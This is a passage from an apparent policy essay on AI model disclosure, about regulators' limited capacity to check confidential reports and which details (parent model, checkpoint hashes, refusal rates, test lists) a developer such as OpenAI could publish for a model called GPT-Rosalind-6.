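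Confidential disclosure also depends on someone reading the files and testing the claims. The Commission can request information and evaluate models itself, but it acknowledged in 2025 that the field of outside evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent. A regulator with too few specialists could end up with reports that nobody has checked. An independent laboratory with access to both models could check the claims instead and publish only the results.

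A developer could be open without revealing its methods by publishing the parent model's name, the checkpoint hashes, the refusal rates and the list of carried-over tests. It could share the detailed data, the computing figures and the test questions only with regulators and evaluators. OpenAI could do this for GPT-Rosalind-6 by adding a page or two to its system card, and it should already have most of the information.
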